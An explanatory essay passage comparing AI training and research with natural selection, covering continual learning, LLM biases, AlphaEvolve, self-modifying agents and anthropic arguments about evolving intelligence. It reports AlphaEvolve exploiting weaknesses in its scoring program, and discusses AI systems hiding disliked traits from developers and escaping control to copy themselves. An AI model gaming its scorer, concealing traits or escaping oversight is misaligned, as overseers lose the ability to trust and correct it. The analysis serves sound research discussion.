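*Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang et al., 2026) surveys attempts to prevent forgetting. One approach is to mix old examples into the new training. Others remove the part of each update that would increase error on old tasks, penalise changes to parameters that matter for those tasks, or give each new task its own parameters. Reinforcement learning also tends to cause less forgetting than training on text the model didn't produce, because the model stays closer to its earlier behaviour. Some apparent forgetting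 is recoverable because the model still has the knowledge but has stopped applying it to the task.

These remedies help, but none has solved the problem. In Thede and colleagues' medical tests, further training raised scores on the newest facts by up to 50 points, but 20 to 30 points of that gain disappeared as later batches arrived. MEMOIR gained 48 points and lost 32 of them. No method combined strong learning with stable memory, since those that kept old facts better had learned less in the first place.

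Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" and has founded a company with Javed to work on it. In the Sequoia Capital interview, he proposes giving every parameter its own step size, so that most would barely change when the network learned something new. His algorithm also keeps adding units with random weights, because ordinary training gradually reduces the variety that the random starting weights provided. He hopes to combine these ideas within the next couple of years, so the cure is not yet available for large language models.

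Google Research published a different approach in October 2026. Search Engine Journal's *Google's Next Update Won't Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* describes a model that alternates between use and a "sleep" phase. During sleep, the model moves recent information into previously dormant parameters, so that new facts don't overwrite old ones, and then trains on examples it generates itself. In a test where it learned to translate into a series of new languages, it got only slightly worse at the earlier ones. Google hasn't said that any of its products use this method.

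Researchers at Georgia Tech update models by training them on artificial news articles and questions about new events. Inc. Russia reports that this raised one model's accuracy on invented future events to 79%, compared with 54% for a rival method, and that the training worked especially well for questions linking several events. These results are better than most of the medical ones, but accuracy on exact figures such as wind speeds sometimes fell, and ordinary search handled those better.

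A few companies already update deployed models. According to Javed, the programming tool Cursor collects data from many users and then updates the weights of its autocomplete model in one batch. He says that updating from a single example would damage what the model has already learned, which makes it hard to teach one user's copy something specific. Most developers still rely on notes, instructions and libraries of reusable programs stored outside the network. These are safe and easy to correct, but the model has to look up things that a colleague with a year's experience in the job would usually remember.

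### Whether models avoid human biases

Some of Sotala's "human handicaps" come from limited computing power. People use quick rules because working everything out would take too long. He cites evidence that people with higher general intelligence are less prone to overconfidence and hindsight bias, the feeling that one knew the outcome all along. More computation might reduce such errors in a digital mind too. Other biases serve a social purpose. People may believe they'll succeed because confidence attracts allies, or react to an idea emotionally and then find respectable reasons for the reaction. Sotala thought an artificial mind might never have these biases.

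He was writing before developers trained AI systems on trillions of words written by people and then adjusted them to give answers that people liked. Both stages can pass on human faults. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large Language Models Show Amplified Cognitive Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, gave the same moral dilemmas to people and to several language models. People often prefer harm that results from doing nothing to harm that results from acting, a tendency known as omission bias. The models showed this bias more strongly. Unlike the people, most of the models also leaned towards answering "no", so rewording the question could reverse their advice. Comparing models with and without fine-tuning suggested that both biases came mainly from turning the models into chatbots. Developers have since replaced the models tested, and newer ones may behave differently.

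Models can also answer a more familiar question than the one they face, like the people in Sotala's example about company growth. When Karpathy wrote his own version of a standard component for a program, the models helping him kept trying to replace it with the standard one. Mowshowitz has noticed the same tendency. Such faults are at least easier to measure in models than in people, because a tester can ask one instance a question, give a reworded version to another instance with no memory of the first, and repeat this thousands of times.

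## Setting AI development beside natural selection, step by step

Natural selection produced brains that learn, and developers write training programs that produce neural networks. Both cases have an outer process, the search that produces a learner, and an inner process, what the learner then does by itself. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, illustrates the parallel in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* with a network that plays Pac-Man. The network turns pixels into moves, as a brain turns sensations into actions. In the outer process, gradient descent edits the network, much as natural selection edited the brain.

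This parallel is hard to use because more than one layer of AI development resembles evolution, and someone who switches between comparisons in the middle of an argument can reach almost any conclusion. A training run could correspond to evolution, or to what one animal learns in its lifetime. The research field as a whole could also correspond to evolution, since people try designs, keep the good ones and copy them.

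### Seven features compared

The training figures in the table are for the 200-billion-parameter model from earlier, trained on 15 trillion tokens in 100 days. If each batch holds 10 million tokens, the run has 1.5 million steps of about six seconds each.

| Feature | Natural selection of brains | Learning in one lifetime | One training run | The research field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of variation | Mutation and the mixing of parents' genes | Experience and trying things out | A calculated change to every parameter | Ideas from engineers and, increasingly, from AI agents |
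| What succeeds | Whatever leaves more offspring | Whatever the brain's own reward signals favour | Whatever lowers the measured error or raises a score | Whatever does well in tests and in the market |
| What carries over | The genome | Synapses, until death | All the parameters, to the next step and to every copy | Papers, code, data and trained models |
| Information gained per step | A few bits per generation, or perhaps thousands | About 0.7 bits per waking second, judging by recall tests | At most about 2 million bits | No agreed measure |
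| Foresight | None | Planning | None beyond the local slope of the error | Partial |
| Freedom to redesign | Every intermediate form has to survive and reproduce | The brain's general layout stays the same | Only the parameter values change | A team can start again from nothing |
| Time per cycle | About 25 years in humans | Under a second to years | About 6 seconds | Weeks to a year or more |

No column matches natural selection on every row. Like natural selection, a training run lacks foresight, but it differs in how variation arises and how much information each step can add. The research field has something like lineages of designs, but its researchers plan ahead.

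### A training run as evolution

Andrej Karpathy defended a cautious version of this matching in October 2025, in an interview that Dwarkesh Patel published as *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. He called pretraining "crappy evolution" because evolution gives an animal a great deal before it learns anything, and pretraining is the practical way to give a network a comparable start, from which reinforcement learning can continue. But he doesn't think the resulting models are much like animals. He calls them "ghosts" because developers train them to imitate documents that people have put on the internet.

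The two processes differ most in how they find improvements. A mutation arises whether or not it would help, while gradient descent calculates which way to move every parameter. Half of all small random steps would make a network worse, and those that help would typically gain less than a gradient step of the same length. This difference grows with the size of the network, because typically only about 1/√*d* of a random change lies along the best direction in a network with *d* parameters. With 200 billion parameters, a small random step that helps would typically gain only about two millionths as much as a gradient step of the same length.

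A training run also has no population. It changes one network step by step, and that network doesn't reproduce or compete with others. Training therefore doesn't meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection, which are variation, inheritance and differences in reproduction.

The amount of information gained per step is harder to compare. A simple estimate is that if a fraction *s* of the young survive to breed, selection can add at most log₂(1/*s*) bits per generation, or 3 bits if one in eight survives. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, part of the 2025 online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, similarly gives human ancestors a handful of bits per generation. But sex may raise the limit considerably. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) cites a model by the physicist David MacKay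 in which each gene contributes separately to an organism's success. In that model, a population that only mutates gains about one bit per generation, while one that also mixes its genes through sex can gain up to roughly the square root of the genome's size. If 100 million positions in the genome matter, the limit is about 10,000 bits.

At five bits a generation, selection would have passed on 150 kilobytes of information over the roughly 240,000 generations since human ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. At 10,000 bits a generation, the total would be 300 megabytes. Selection does pass information through a narrow bottleneck, but estimates of its width differ by a factor of 2,000.

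The example model can store 3.2×10¹² bits, or about 2 million bits for each of its 1.5 million training steps. This is an upper bound, but even a hundredth of it would exceed MacKay's limit.

Yudkowsky and Soares think the bottleneck affects what kind of mind results. Looking friendly helped human ancestors survive. A few genes can't hold a complete guide to faking friendship, so the simplest way to make people who looked like good friends was to make people who were. Gradient descent has room for a huge number of separate conversational patterns, so it can produce friendly text without producing the motive. In the supplement, they compare this to a system learning to predict what drunk people say without getting drunk. The argument shows that friendly text is weak evidence of friendly motives, but not which motives training does produce, and they concede that gradient descent favours simpler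 solutions to some extent too.

Natural selection has more freedom than gradient descent in that it can change how genes build an organism, while gradient descent only adjusts numbers within a structure that engineers have chosen. In Llama 3.1 405B, one of Meta's language models, that structure has 126 layers with about four sequential operations in each, which limits the model to about 500 sequential steps per token. Yudkowsky and Soares offer the "wild guess" that models of 2024 were vast collections of fairly shallow patterns, partly because of this limit. They found the description harder to apply to the models of 2025. A model that writes out its reasoning can exceed 500 steps, because each new token lets it build on the last.

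### What fits in a genome

The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs. Each is one of four possibilities, so it holds 2 bits, and the genome holds about 6×10⁹ bits, or 750 megabytes. (In the interview, Patel says three gigabytes, which is the size if each base pair is stored as one byte.) Much of the genome is repetitive DNA with no known use. The example model takes up 400 gigabytes, about 530 times as much as the genome.

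Even at one bit each, a brain's 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses would fill between 17,000 and 170,000 genomes, and identifying which of 86 billion neurons each one connects to would take another 36 bits per synapse. Parents therefore can't pass on the strengths of their synapses through their DNA. The genome can only encode rules for how cells grow, connect and change with experience. As Patel put it to Karpathy, evolution seems to have found the algorithm for learning during a lifetime.

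Karpathy agreed that the compression must be dramatic, but pointed out that a zebra runs after its mother within minutes of birth. Some skills are evidently in the genome. They can fit there because a short rule can specify many connections. For example, a rule that each neuron connects to the next area in the same order as its neighbours takes very few bits and can lay out a whole map of the visual field. The genome's size limits how many unrelated details it can hold, but complicated behaviour doesn't always need many of them.

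Whether animals inherit a skill or learn it depends on the environment. Patel reports an argument by the writer Gwern Branwen that intelligence evolves only within a narrow range of conditions, because selection can directly build in anything that matters enough and stays the same, and does not favour learning things that hardly matter. Karpathy adds that environments have to be unpredictable, so that animals need to work things out after birth.

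The genome argument weakens the comparison between pretraining and evolution, since pretraining stores facts in bulk. Karpathy answers that the network takes in knowledge during pretraining but also learns general methods, such as how to pick up a new pattern from the text in front of it. He would like to remove much of the knowledge and keep what he calls the "cognitive core", because he suspects that models rely too much on what they remember. If researchers could do this without losing ability, the core would be the better counterpart to what evolution passes on.

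We can't tell from size alone whether the genome is more like a model's weights or the program that trains them. Suppose the training program has 10,000 lines of 40 characters each, or 400 kilobytes. The genome would be about 1,900 times as large as the program, and the weights about 530 times as large as the genome. The genome also has to specify a liver and an immune system, while the program depends on chips and software libraries that other people designed.

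### A training run as learning in one lifetime

Writing when GPT-3 was the best-known large language model, Byrnes preferred to match the genome with the source code, learning within a lifetime with training, and an adult's thinking with the trained network. On this view, the engineers who write the code take the place of evolution.

Byrnes was arguing against a forecast that people would run an automated search for an algorithm, that the search rather than the people would do most of the design work, and that the resulting algorithm would be generally intelligent without the search continuing to run. He expected at least one of these predictions to fail. He argued that researchers had invented every well-known learning method directly, just as the Wright brothers borrowed ideas from soaring birds instead of breeding flying machines. He thought automated search suits things that are complicated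 but need little computation to run, such as an image classifier. A learning algorithm, by contrast, has simple principles but can take weeks to run once on a supercomputer.

Language models provide some evidence against Byrnes. They can learn a new pattern from examples in their context while their parameters stay fixed. Engineers didn't write the method they use to do this; gradient descent produced it during pretraining. As in evolution, an outer process produced an inner learner. Karpathy recalls research in which a network given pairs of numbers lying on a line seemed to fit the line by something like its own small gradient descent. Byrnes knew that GPT-3 could learn in context but doubted that this was the right kind of learning for general intelligence. The question remains open, because what a model learns in context doesn't outlast the context.

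Patel compares the two kinds of learning by how much a model stores per token. Llama 3 70B trained on 15 trillion tokens, so its weights have room for only about 0.07 bits per token. When it reads text in context, it keeps about 320 kilobytes of intermediate results per token, some 35 million times as much. This ratio greatly exaggerates the difference in learning, since one token can't teach a model anything like 320 kilobytes of new information. But it helps explain why a model can discuss a chapter in its context accurately and remember the same chapter only vaguely from training.

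Richard Sutton rejects the idea that pretraining resembles how animals learn. In the September 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, he told Patel that animals learn by predicting what will happen and by trying things and seeing the consequences. Nobody shows a baby the correct way to move its eyes, he argued, whereas a language model learns from examples of what a person said in some situation, and it will never have that guidance in normal use. He added that squirrels don't go to school, and that anyone who understood a squirrel would be almost all the way to understanding human intelligence.

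Patel objected that people also learn a great deal by imitation. Hunting seals in the Arctic involves a long series of steps that nobody could work out alone, so the young have to copy their elders. Sutton accepted this but considered it a small addition to the trial-and-error learning that people share with other animals.

Karpathy used the zebra partly to answer Sutton. If evolution has already built in much of what an animal needs, animals are poor evidence that one algorithm could learn everything from scratch. Karpathy is right about where animals start, but that doesn't refute Sutton's account of how they learn afterwards. They still disagree about whether human text is a good substitute for the start that evolution provides. Models that begin with text and then learn from scored attempts have become very good at mathematics, which favours Karpathy. Sutton replies that mathematics is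 a special case, because a system can calculate the consequences of a mathematical step but has to discover the consequences of an action in the physical world.

Digital systems can also combine lifetime learning and inheritance in a way that animals can't. In the Sequoia Capital interview, Sutton says he expects people to copy an experienced robot and let the copy keep learning, instead of training each new one from the beginning. Quintin Pope similarly argues in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* that AI training has no outer process that deletes each learner after a single step.

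### The research field as evolution

AI research loosely meets Lewontin's conditions. Developers try many designs, other developers copy some of these more than others, and new designs resemble the ones they came from. Boudry and Friederich point out in *The Selfish Machine?* that these conditions are a minimum and that a process can be more or less Darwinian. They use the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's framework, which compares evolving populations on several scales, such as how accurately they reproduce and whether small changes lead to gradual improvement.

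On several of these scales, AI research is far from a typical case of natural selection. Animals inherit their genes from their parents, so their ancestry forms a branching tree, whereas companies copy from rivals and combine ideas from unrelated projects. When Google researchers published the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, in 2017, developers everywhere could adopt it without waiting for it to spread through generations of descendants. Boudry and Friederich note that bacteria also exchange genes between lineages, but this is much less common in animals.

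Engineers can also make large changes at once because they have some idea of what will work. An animal with half a new kind of eye has to survive with it, but a research team can work for a year on a design that is useless until the last week, or discard a working system and start again.

AI development also selects for different traits than natural selection does. Karpathy writes in *The space of minds* that "commercial evolution" shapes language models much more than biological evolution does. A model has to solve the user's problem or win the user's approval. It may still sell well if it can't count the letters in a word, whereas an animal may die if it fails badly at any essential task. He thinks this helps explain why models have such uneven abilities.

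### Where natural selection wastes effort

Shulman and Bostrom list reasons why natural selection is an inefficient way to make intelligence. They were considering engineers who might evolve intelligent software, but most of the reasons also apply to AI development in general.

- **Intelligence was never the target.** Selection favoured better brains only where they paid for themselves in offspring, while engineers can reward ability directly.
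- **Dangerous surroundings make learning less valuable.** An animal that will probably die young has little time to use what it learns. A useful change to the brain then spreads slowly, and so do later changes that depend on it.
- **Most selection concerned other things.** Immune systems and parasites, for example, evolve continually in response to each other. Engineers can also skip the chemistry of the cell, because computers run on electricity.
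- **Populations get stuck.** If every small change to a design makes it worse, selection can't reach a better design that is further away. Engineers can notice this and explore more widely, or set a series of gradually harder tests.
- **The same failures recur.** Mutations that have always been lethal keep appearing, and nothing in the process records that they failed. Selection also makes no use of the fact that similar mutations tend to have similar effects.
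- **Testing is slow.** In nature, testing a brain takes a lifetime. A program can measure a skill in far less time, often in a simplified setting such as a game or a set of mathematical problems.

Gradient descent avoids some of this waste. It calculates the effects of all the parameters together, so it doesn't have to test billions of changes one by one. But it too can settle on a solution that no small change improves.

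As Shulman and Bostrom also mention, natural selection had the great advantage of testing organisms in a physical world that nobody had to build. An engineer has to build a simulation or use real equipment, and a simulation may leave out whatever made intelligence useful. Shulman and Bostrom doubt that the best setting for evolving intelligence would copy nature closely. AI's success with mathematics and programming supports their view for skills of that kind, but it is weaker evidence about skills that depend on the physical world.

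### Competition among AI systems

Some researchers expect natural selection to act on AI systems. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2023 that AI systems will vary, some will do better than others, and developers will keep and copy features of the successful ones. Because natural selection often produces selfish behaviour, he expects it to do so in AI. In Boudry and Friederich's summary of his argument, companies and governments will adopt the most effective agents to beat their rivals, and those agents will tend to seek power and have weak moral constraints. The blogger bturtel, in *Darwin's LLMs*, also treats AI models as replicators (things that get copied) and argues that natural selection is already shaping them, whatever their developers intend.

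Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets the minimum conditions but reject the conclusion. Farm animals and dogs meet them too, yet breeders have made many dogs obedient and gentle by preventing aggressive ones from reproducing. Domestication, as biologists use the term, depends on who controls reproduction, and people still decide which AI systems to develop, copy and withdraw. They argue that selection produces selfishness by default only when it is blind. They don't claim that domesticated AI is necessarily safe, since breeders have also produced fighting dogs, and an army could develop AI that is equally aggressive.

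Hendrycks can reply that a market has no single breeder. Each company may want safe products, but competition still pushes all of them towards risky ones. Boudry and Friederich answer with aviation and nuclear power, which both became much safer despite commercial pressure. Airlines suffer when their planes crash, and regulators can concentrate on a limited set of known failures. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI has many more uses than a reactor and that its developers understand it less well. But they observe that breeders understood genes even less than developers understand AI and still controlled the results, although crops such as potatoes occasionally turned poisonous.

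The argument is strongest for faults that customers can see. Breeders select for traits they can measure, and other traits may come along with them. People bred pugs for flat faces, for example, and got dogs that have trouble breathing. Similarly, if customers prefer an assistant that agrees with them, competition will favour agreement over accuracy, even though nobody chose inaccuracy.

Another difficulty is that a system may understand what its developers are selecting for and hide the traits they would reject. Boudry and Friederich reply that a system would need some selfishness before it had a reason to hide it, so hiding can't explain where selfishness comes from. That is a fair answer to the claim that natural selection would produce selfishness, but it is less reassuring about safety. Training might produce some initial selfishness in another way, and a test that the system can recognise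 wouldn't remove it.

Boudry and Friederich do agree with Hendrycks about AI systems that escape human control and copy themselves, which they compare to domestic animals going feral. Such systems would compete for computing time and money, and selection would then favour whatever helped them spread. Selection also needs variation. DNA copying in complex cells makes at most about one lasting error per 10 billion base pairs, but software can check every bit of a copy, so most computer viruses spread without evolving. An AI system that could retrain or edit its copies would supply that variation. Boudry and Friederich think it might then direct its own development with more foresight than natural selection has, which would make the process less Darwinian but not necessarily safer for people.

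### Programs that breed programs

An ordinary training run breeds nothing, but some AI methods really do keep a population of candidates. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in May 2025, evolves computer programs:

1. A person supplies a starting program and a second program that scores results.
2. The system chooses a parent from a database of earlier programs, along with some other good ones for ideas.
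3. A language model reads them and proposes changes to the parent.
4. The scoring program runs the new version.
5. The system stores versions that score well or differ usefully from the rest, and repeats the process.

DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The previous best general method, which applies a technique from 1969 twice, needed 49. On more than 50 open mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known result in about 75% of cases and improved on it in about 20%. It also found a scheduling rule that, according to the company, recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing capacity worldwide.

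A language model trained on a great deal of code proposes changes that often make sense, so the system wastes far fewer trials than random mutation would. The Japanese company Sakana AI reported that its similar system, ShinkaEvolve, achieved a record result on a circle-packing problem after trying only about 150 programs. The variation is directed and a person chooses the goal, so in Boudry and Friederich's terms this is breeding by someone who knows genetics well.

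The method works only when a program can score the proposed solutions. Later in 2025 the mathematicians Bogdan Georgiev, Javier Gómez-Serrano, Terence Tao and Adam Wagner tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. It matched the best known results in most cases and beat them in several, but it sometimes exploited weaknesses in the scoring program instead of solving the problem. Natural selection similarly favours whatever increases reproduction, whether or not an engineer would call it an improvement.

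The Darwin Gödel Machine, from researchers at the University of British Columbia and Sakana AI, applies the idea to programming agents that modify themselves. It is named after an older proposal by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber for a machine that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the change helps. Such proofs are rarely possible, so the newer system tests changes instead. It keeps an archive of agents and picks parents from it, favoring those with high scores and those with few offspring. Each parent examines its own failures and edits its own code, and the system adds the child to the archive if it still works.

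In the 2025 experiments, the agents' score on SWE-bench, a collection of real programming tasks, rose from 20% to 50% over 80 rounds. Their score on a second benchmark, which covers several programming languages, rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had given themselves better editing tools and ways to compare several attempted solutions. Versions of the experiment did worse if they had no archive or if the agent making the changes never improved. The archive matters because a mediocre agent can have excellent descendants, and a system that always built on the current best agent would miss them.

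The experiment changed only the software around the language model, whose parameters stayed fixed. This is a form of inheritance, but only of tools and working methods. One run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, even though the agents only had to pass programming tests.

A later system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine (2025), changed how parents are chosen. It selects them by how good their descendants are likely to be, something natural selection can't do. Its developers found that an agent's own score predicted this poorly, so they estimated it from the results of the descendants each lineage already had. They reported better agents for less computing time.

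### Evolving a model's parameters

Evolution strategies change the parameters themselves. The program makes *n* copies of a model, adds a different set of small random numbers εᵢ to each copy's parameters θ, and gives each copy a score Rᵢ on some task. It adjusts the scores so that their average is zero and then updates the original:

θ ← θ + α · (1/n) · Σ Rᵢ εᵢ

Here α sets the size of the step. The update moves the parameters toward random changes that raised the score and away from those that lowered it. The program combines the results from all the copies into one new model, rather than selecting a copy to be the next parent, so the method is closer to estimating the gradient than to natural selection.

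In theory, evolution strategies should work badly for large models. With *n* copies and *d* parameters, only about √(*n*/*d*) of the combined step lies along the true gradient. For 30 copies of a model with 7 billion parameters, that is less than one part in 10,000. Yet *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) reported that 30 copies were enough to fine-tune models with billions of parameters, and that the method beat standard reinforcement learning on an arithmetic puzzle. A plausible explanation is that pretraining has already given the model most of the abilities it needs, so many different small changes will improve it on a narrow task.

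The random part of the step may still damage a model's other abilities. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (Abdi and colleagues, 2026) found that the method came close to reinforcement learning on mathematics and reasoning with similar computation, but models trained this way lost more of their earlier abilities. The updates were much larger overall and affected more of the parameters.

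Other researchers have reduced the computation needed to test many copies. A random change to a table of 10,000 by 10,000 parameters normally needs 100 million random numbers. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) instead builds each change by multiplying two much smaller tables, which can reduce the number to 20,000. With very large populations, this made training billion-parameter models about a hundred times faster than with ordinary evolution strategies. The researchers also pretrained a small language model this way, using only whole-number arithmetic and no gradients, though that is still a long way from pretraining a large model.

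## Using evolution as evidence that human-level AI can be built

Some people argue that since natural selection produced human intelligence without planning, engineers, who can plan, should be able to produce it too. Hans Moravec made this argument in 1976, using flight as a comparison. Shulman and Bostrom quote him as saying that birds, bats and insects "clearly demonstrated the possibility before our culture mastered it". He thought the existence of intelligent animals should likewise make us very confident that we can match them "in short order".

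The flight example supports the first of these claims better than the second. Birds showed that something heavier than air could fly, but people watched them for thousands of years before anyone built an aeroplane.

### Chalmers's argument

The philosopher David Chalmers set the argument out formally. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, gives it two premises and a conclusion:

1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence.
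2. If evolution produced human-level intelligence, then we can produce AI before long.
3. Therefore, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

"AI" here means a system at least as intelligent as an average person, judged only by its behaviour, so the argument doesn't depend on whether machines can be conscious. "Before long" means within centuries. "Defeaters" are things that stop people from using an ability they have, such as a nuclear war or a decision to ban the research.

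Chalmers notes that someone could resist the second premise by claiming that evolution had supernatural help, needed a history too complicated to repeat, or was enormously lucky. To deal with these objections, he adds the words "mechanically and nonmiraculously" to both premises. Anyone who believes in supernatural help or extraordinary luck must then reject the first premise instead of the second. But a process can be mechanical and nonmiraculous and still depend on luck, as a lottery draw does, so the revised wording shows where the disagreement about luck lies without settling it.

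### Two versions of the argument

Shulman and Bostrom separate two arguments that people often run together. Both begin with the same two premises:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If it did, then producing human intelligence is "non-hard" for evolution. Roughly, most planets with life would also develop it.

The argument from problem difficulty continues:

3. If the task is non-hard for evolution, it isn't extremely difficult for engineers.
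4. If it isn't extremely difficult for engineers, they will probably do it before too long.

The third premise of the argument from evolutionary algorithms is instead that computers will soon be fast enough to repeat natural selection's search on a human timescale. The conclusion is that engineers could then evolve human-level intelligence in software, whether or not they understood the result.

Shulman and Bostrom accept that evolution produced human intelligence, and they grant the fourth premise of the first argument. The third premise needs other support, because evolution's success is not evidence of engineers' skill. They also point out that someone confident enough in engineers wouldn't need the argument, since such engineers could solve even problems that evolution had failed to solve.

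Other inventions provide some of that support. Shulman's *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?* lists fire, supersonic flight and nuclear fission as hard for evolution but relatively easy for a modern civilisation. He treats evolution's success as an upper limit on a problem's difficulty, and expects the difficulty for people to be well below it. The size of the gap varies, though. Animals grow from a single cell and heal their own wounds, but engineers still can't build a machine that does either.

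The third premise of the evolutionary-algorithms argument depends on how much computation evolution used and how much of it engineers could skip. Shulman and Bostrom doubted that engineers could skip enough. Both arguments also rely on the second premise, and the evidence for that premise is less straightforward than it looks.

### Why every observer finds that intelligence evolved

Human-level intelligence might evolve on most planets that have life, or on only one such planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. In both cases, everyone who wonders how easily it evolves lives on a planet where it did. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because only certain outcomes produce observers. People therefore can't infer from their own existence alone that intelligence evolves easily.

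Shulman compares intelligence with sonar, which bats and dolphins use to find their way. If sonar were very hard to evolve, people would probably live on a planet without it, so finding it on Earth is good evidence that it isn't very hard. The same reasoning doesn't work for intelligence, because people could only find themselves on a planet where intelligence had evolved.

The comparison with flight also fails here. People could have evolved on a planet with no flying animals, so birds, bats and insects are fair evidence that evolution can produce flight without extraordinary luck. Human intelligence isn't fair evidence of this kind, because people could only find themselves on a planet where it had evolved.

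A single brain proves that human-level intelligence is physically possible, however lucky its origin, so the objection doesn't cast doubt on that. The luck would matter much less to engineers who could copy a finished design than to those who had to search for one from scratch. Chalmers argues separately that people will eventually be able to simulate a brain closely enough to reproduce its behaviour, and this argument would hold even if Earth were the only planet with intelligent life.

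### Two rules for reasoning about observers

Philosophers disagree about what people should infer from their own existence. Shulman and Bostrom explain the two main approaches with a thought experiment. God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates 10 people, and if it lands tails, he creates 1,000. Each person is alone in a numbered room, and everyone knows the setup. One person then learns that her room is among the first ten. How likely should she think it is that the coin landed heads?

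Under the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), she should reason as if she were a random member of her reference class, the set of observers she counts herself among, which here is everyone God created. Before she learns her room number, she should give heads a probability of 1/2, because the coin is fair and everyone in either case is in her position. If the coin landed heads, she was certain to be in one of the first ten rooms, but if it landed tails, the chance was 1 in 100. Once she learns that she is in one of those rooms, heads is therefore 100 times as likely as tails.

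Under the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), her existence is also evidence that there are many observers. She multiplies the ordinary probability of each possibility by the number of people who would be in her situation. Before she knows her room number, 10 people would be in her situation if heads and 1,000 if tails, so tails is 100 times as likely. Afterwards, 10 people would be in her situation in either case, so heads and tails are equally likely.

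| Rule | Chance of heads before she knows her room | Chance of heads once she knows it is among the first ten |
|---|---|---|
| SSA | 1/2 | 100/101, about 99% |
| SSA with SIA | 1/101, about 1% | 1/2 |

Under SSA, the answer depends on the choice of reference class. If the woman counts only people who have learned that they are in the first ten rooms, her discovery gives her no evidence about the coin, and the probability of heads stays at 1/2. SIA removes this problem because a larger class has more observers but makes each one's situation proportionally rarer, and the two effects cancel. But SIA also implies that anyone who gives even a tiny probability to the possibility that the world contains infinitely many observers like them must end up certain of it, which many people find absurd.

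One of Shulman's examples makes SIA more appealing. A radio station tosses a coin and calls one random number from the directory if it lands heads, or 100 if it lands tails. A listener whose phone rings should clearly think tails is 100 times as likely as heads. SIA treats existing as similar to getting the call. A critic can reply that the cases differ because a listener who wasn't called would still exist and could notice that, but a person who was never created couldn't notice anything.

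### What each rule implies about intelligence

Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), with evolved intelligent beings as the reference class, the existence of human intelligence isn't evidence about whether intelligence is easy or hard to evolve. All such beings live on planets where intelligence evolved, however many of those planets there are. The same applies to anything that intelligence required, but sonar wasn't required, so its presence on Earth is evidence about how often it evolves. If someone starts out thinking it equally likely that sonar appears on 1% or 100% of planets with observers, finding it on Earth makes 100% a hundred times as likely as 1%.

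The self-indication assumption (SIA) strongly favours the hypothesis that intelligence evolves easily, because vastly more observers would be in our position if intelligence evolved on most planets with life than if it evolved on one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. Shulman and Bostrom calculate that someone who accepts SIA should bet ten billion dollars against a cent that the hypothesis that intelligence rarely evolves is false, even if their other evidence favours that hypothesis by a trillion trillion to one.

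Even SIA favours some intermediate difficulty, at which intelligence is fairly common but often evolves late, over intelligence evolving as easily as possible. Intelligence took about 4.5 billion years to appear on Earth, and we see no sign of aliens. If it usually appeared quickly, fewer observers would find themselves in this situation. SIA also favours explanations for the absence of aliens that allow many civilisations like ours, such as that travel between stars is impossible. Shulman and Bostrom add that SIA makes it much more likely that we live in a computer simulation, since simulated observers could greatly outnumber non-simulated ones.

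A forecaster who accepts SIA thus has a strong argument for the second premise, but nearly all of its strength comes from SIA itself, so almost no discovery about biology could overturn the conclusion. Forecasters who want evidence to matter have to look for facts that would probably have been different if intelligence were very hard to evolve.

### Octopuses, crows and elephants

Animals outside the human line can provide such facts. Humans had to have intelligent ancestors, but they could have evolved even if octopuses were not intelligent. When separate lineages develop the same ability independently, biologists call it convergent evolution.

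The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature with a very simple nervous system that lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses have since evolved more nervous tissue for their body size than fish or reptiles, and can remember, use tools and communicate by sight. The ancestors of crows separated from ours about 300 million years ago. Without training, a crow called Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, whose ancestors separated from ours about 100 million years ago, use tools and can recognise themselves in a mirror.

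How much this evidence matters depends on where evolving intelligence might have been difficult. Suppose someone starts with a 50% chance that intelligence is easy to evolve, a 25% chance that there was an enormous obstacle between the worm and the crow, and a 25% chance that the obstacle was somewhere else. Finding that several lineages got as far as crows, octopuses and elephants practically rules out an obstacle between the worm and the crow. The chance that intelligence is easy to evolve then rises to about two thirds, and the chance of an obstacle elsewhere rises to about one third.

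Shulman gives three explanations that fit the evidence from animals. Human-level intelligence may evolve fairly easily from the wormlike ancestor, or there may be a very unlikely step between the intelligence of crows and that of humans. The ancestor may also have been lucky, because something about the neurons it already had may have made large, clever brains possible later. Eyes depend on a similar inheritance. They evolved separately in many lineages and differ greatly in structure, but they all use light-sensitive proteins called opsins, which the animals' common ancestor already had.

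A single lucky event could also have affected several lineages at once. If mammals and birds evolved large brains only because the dinosaurs died out 66 million years ago, then elephants, crows and people all owe their intelligence to the same accident. Octopuses are better evidence, since changes on land might not have affected them in the same way.

Animal brains may also work in ways that wouldn't lead to human-level intelligence, however much evolution improved them. Shulman and Bostrom compare such brains to chess programs, which beat people at chess but can't easily be adapted for other work.

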